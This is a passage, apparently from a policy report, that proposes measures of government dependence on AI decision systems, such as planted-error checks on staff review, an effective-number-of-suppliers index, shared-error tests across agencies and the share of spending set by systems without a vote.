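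| Time to run a service by hand | Days needed to clear a normal week's cases with the system off | Staff may prepare for a drill they know about. |
| Spending set without a vote | Share of the budget that a system allocates and no elected body approves | A council may approve a plan it has not examined. |

Planting mistakes among the decisions that staff review helps to interpret the share they change. If staff change 1% of decisions and catch most of the planted mistakes, the system is probably accurate. If they miss most of the planted mistakes, the review is ineffective.

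A simple count of suppliers hides how unequal their shares are. If *s* is each supplier's share of decisions, a better figure is

effective number of suppliers = 1 ÷ (sum of *s*²)

One supplier with 80% of decisions and two with 10% each count as about 1.5 suppliers. The government should group suppliers that use the same underlying model. Clark and Ershov call for a similar census of petrol-pricing software, because regulators cannot see which stations use which product.

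Even separate models can make the same mistakes, so the government should also run the same 1,000 test files through every agency's system. Suppose three systems each get 10% of the files wrong. If their errors were independent, all three would get about one file wrong. If all three get the same 30 wrong, a person wrongly refused by one agency is more likely to have trouble at the others too.

Delegated spending should be measured as the share for which a system itself set the amounts or the weights, because much spending already follows formulas that legislators voted for. About three-fifths of US federal spending, mostly on pensions and health, continues without an annual vote, but legislators can work out what a change to its formulas would do. If the share set by systems rises while the time needed to run services by hand also rises, legislators are giving up decisions that officials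 would struggle to take back.
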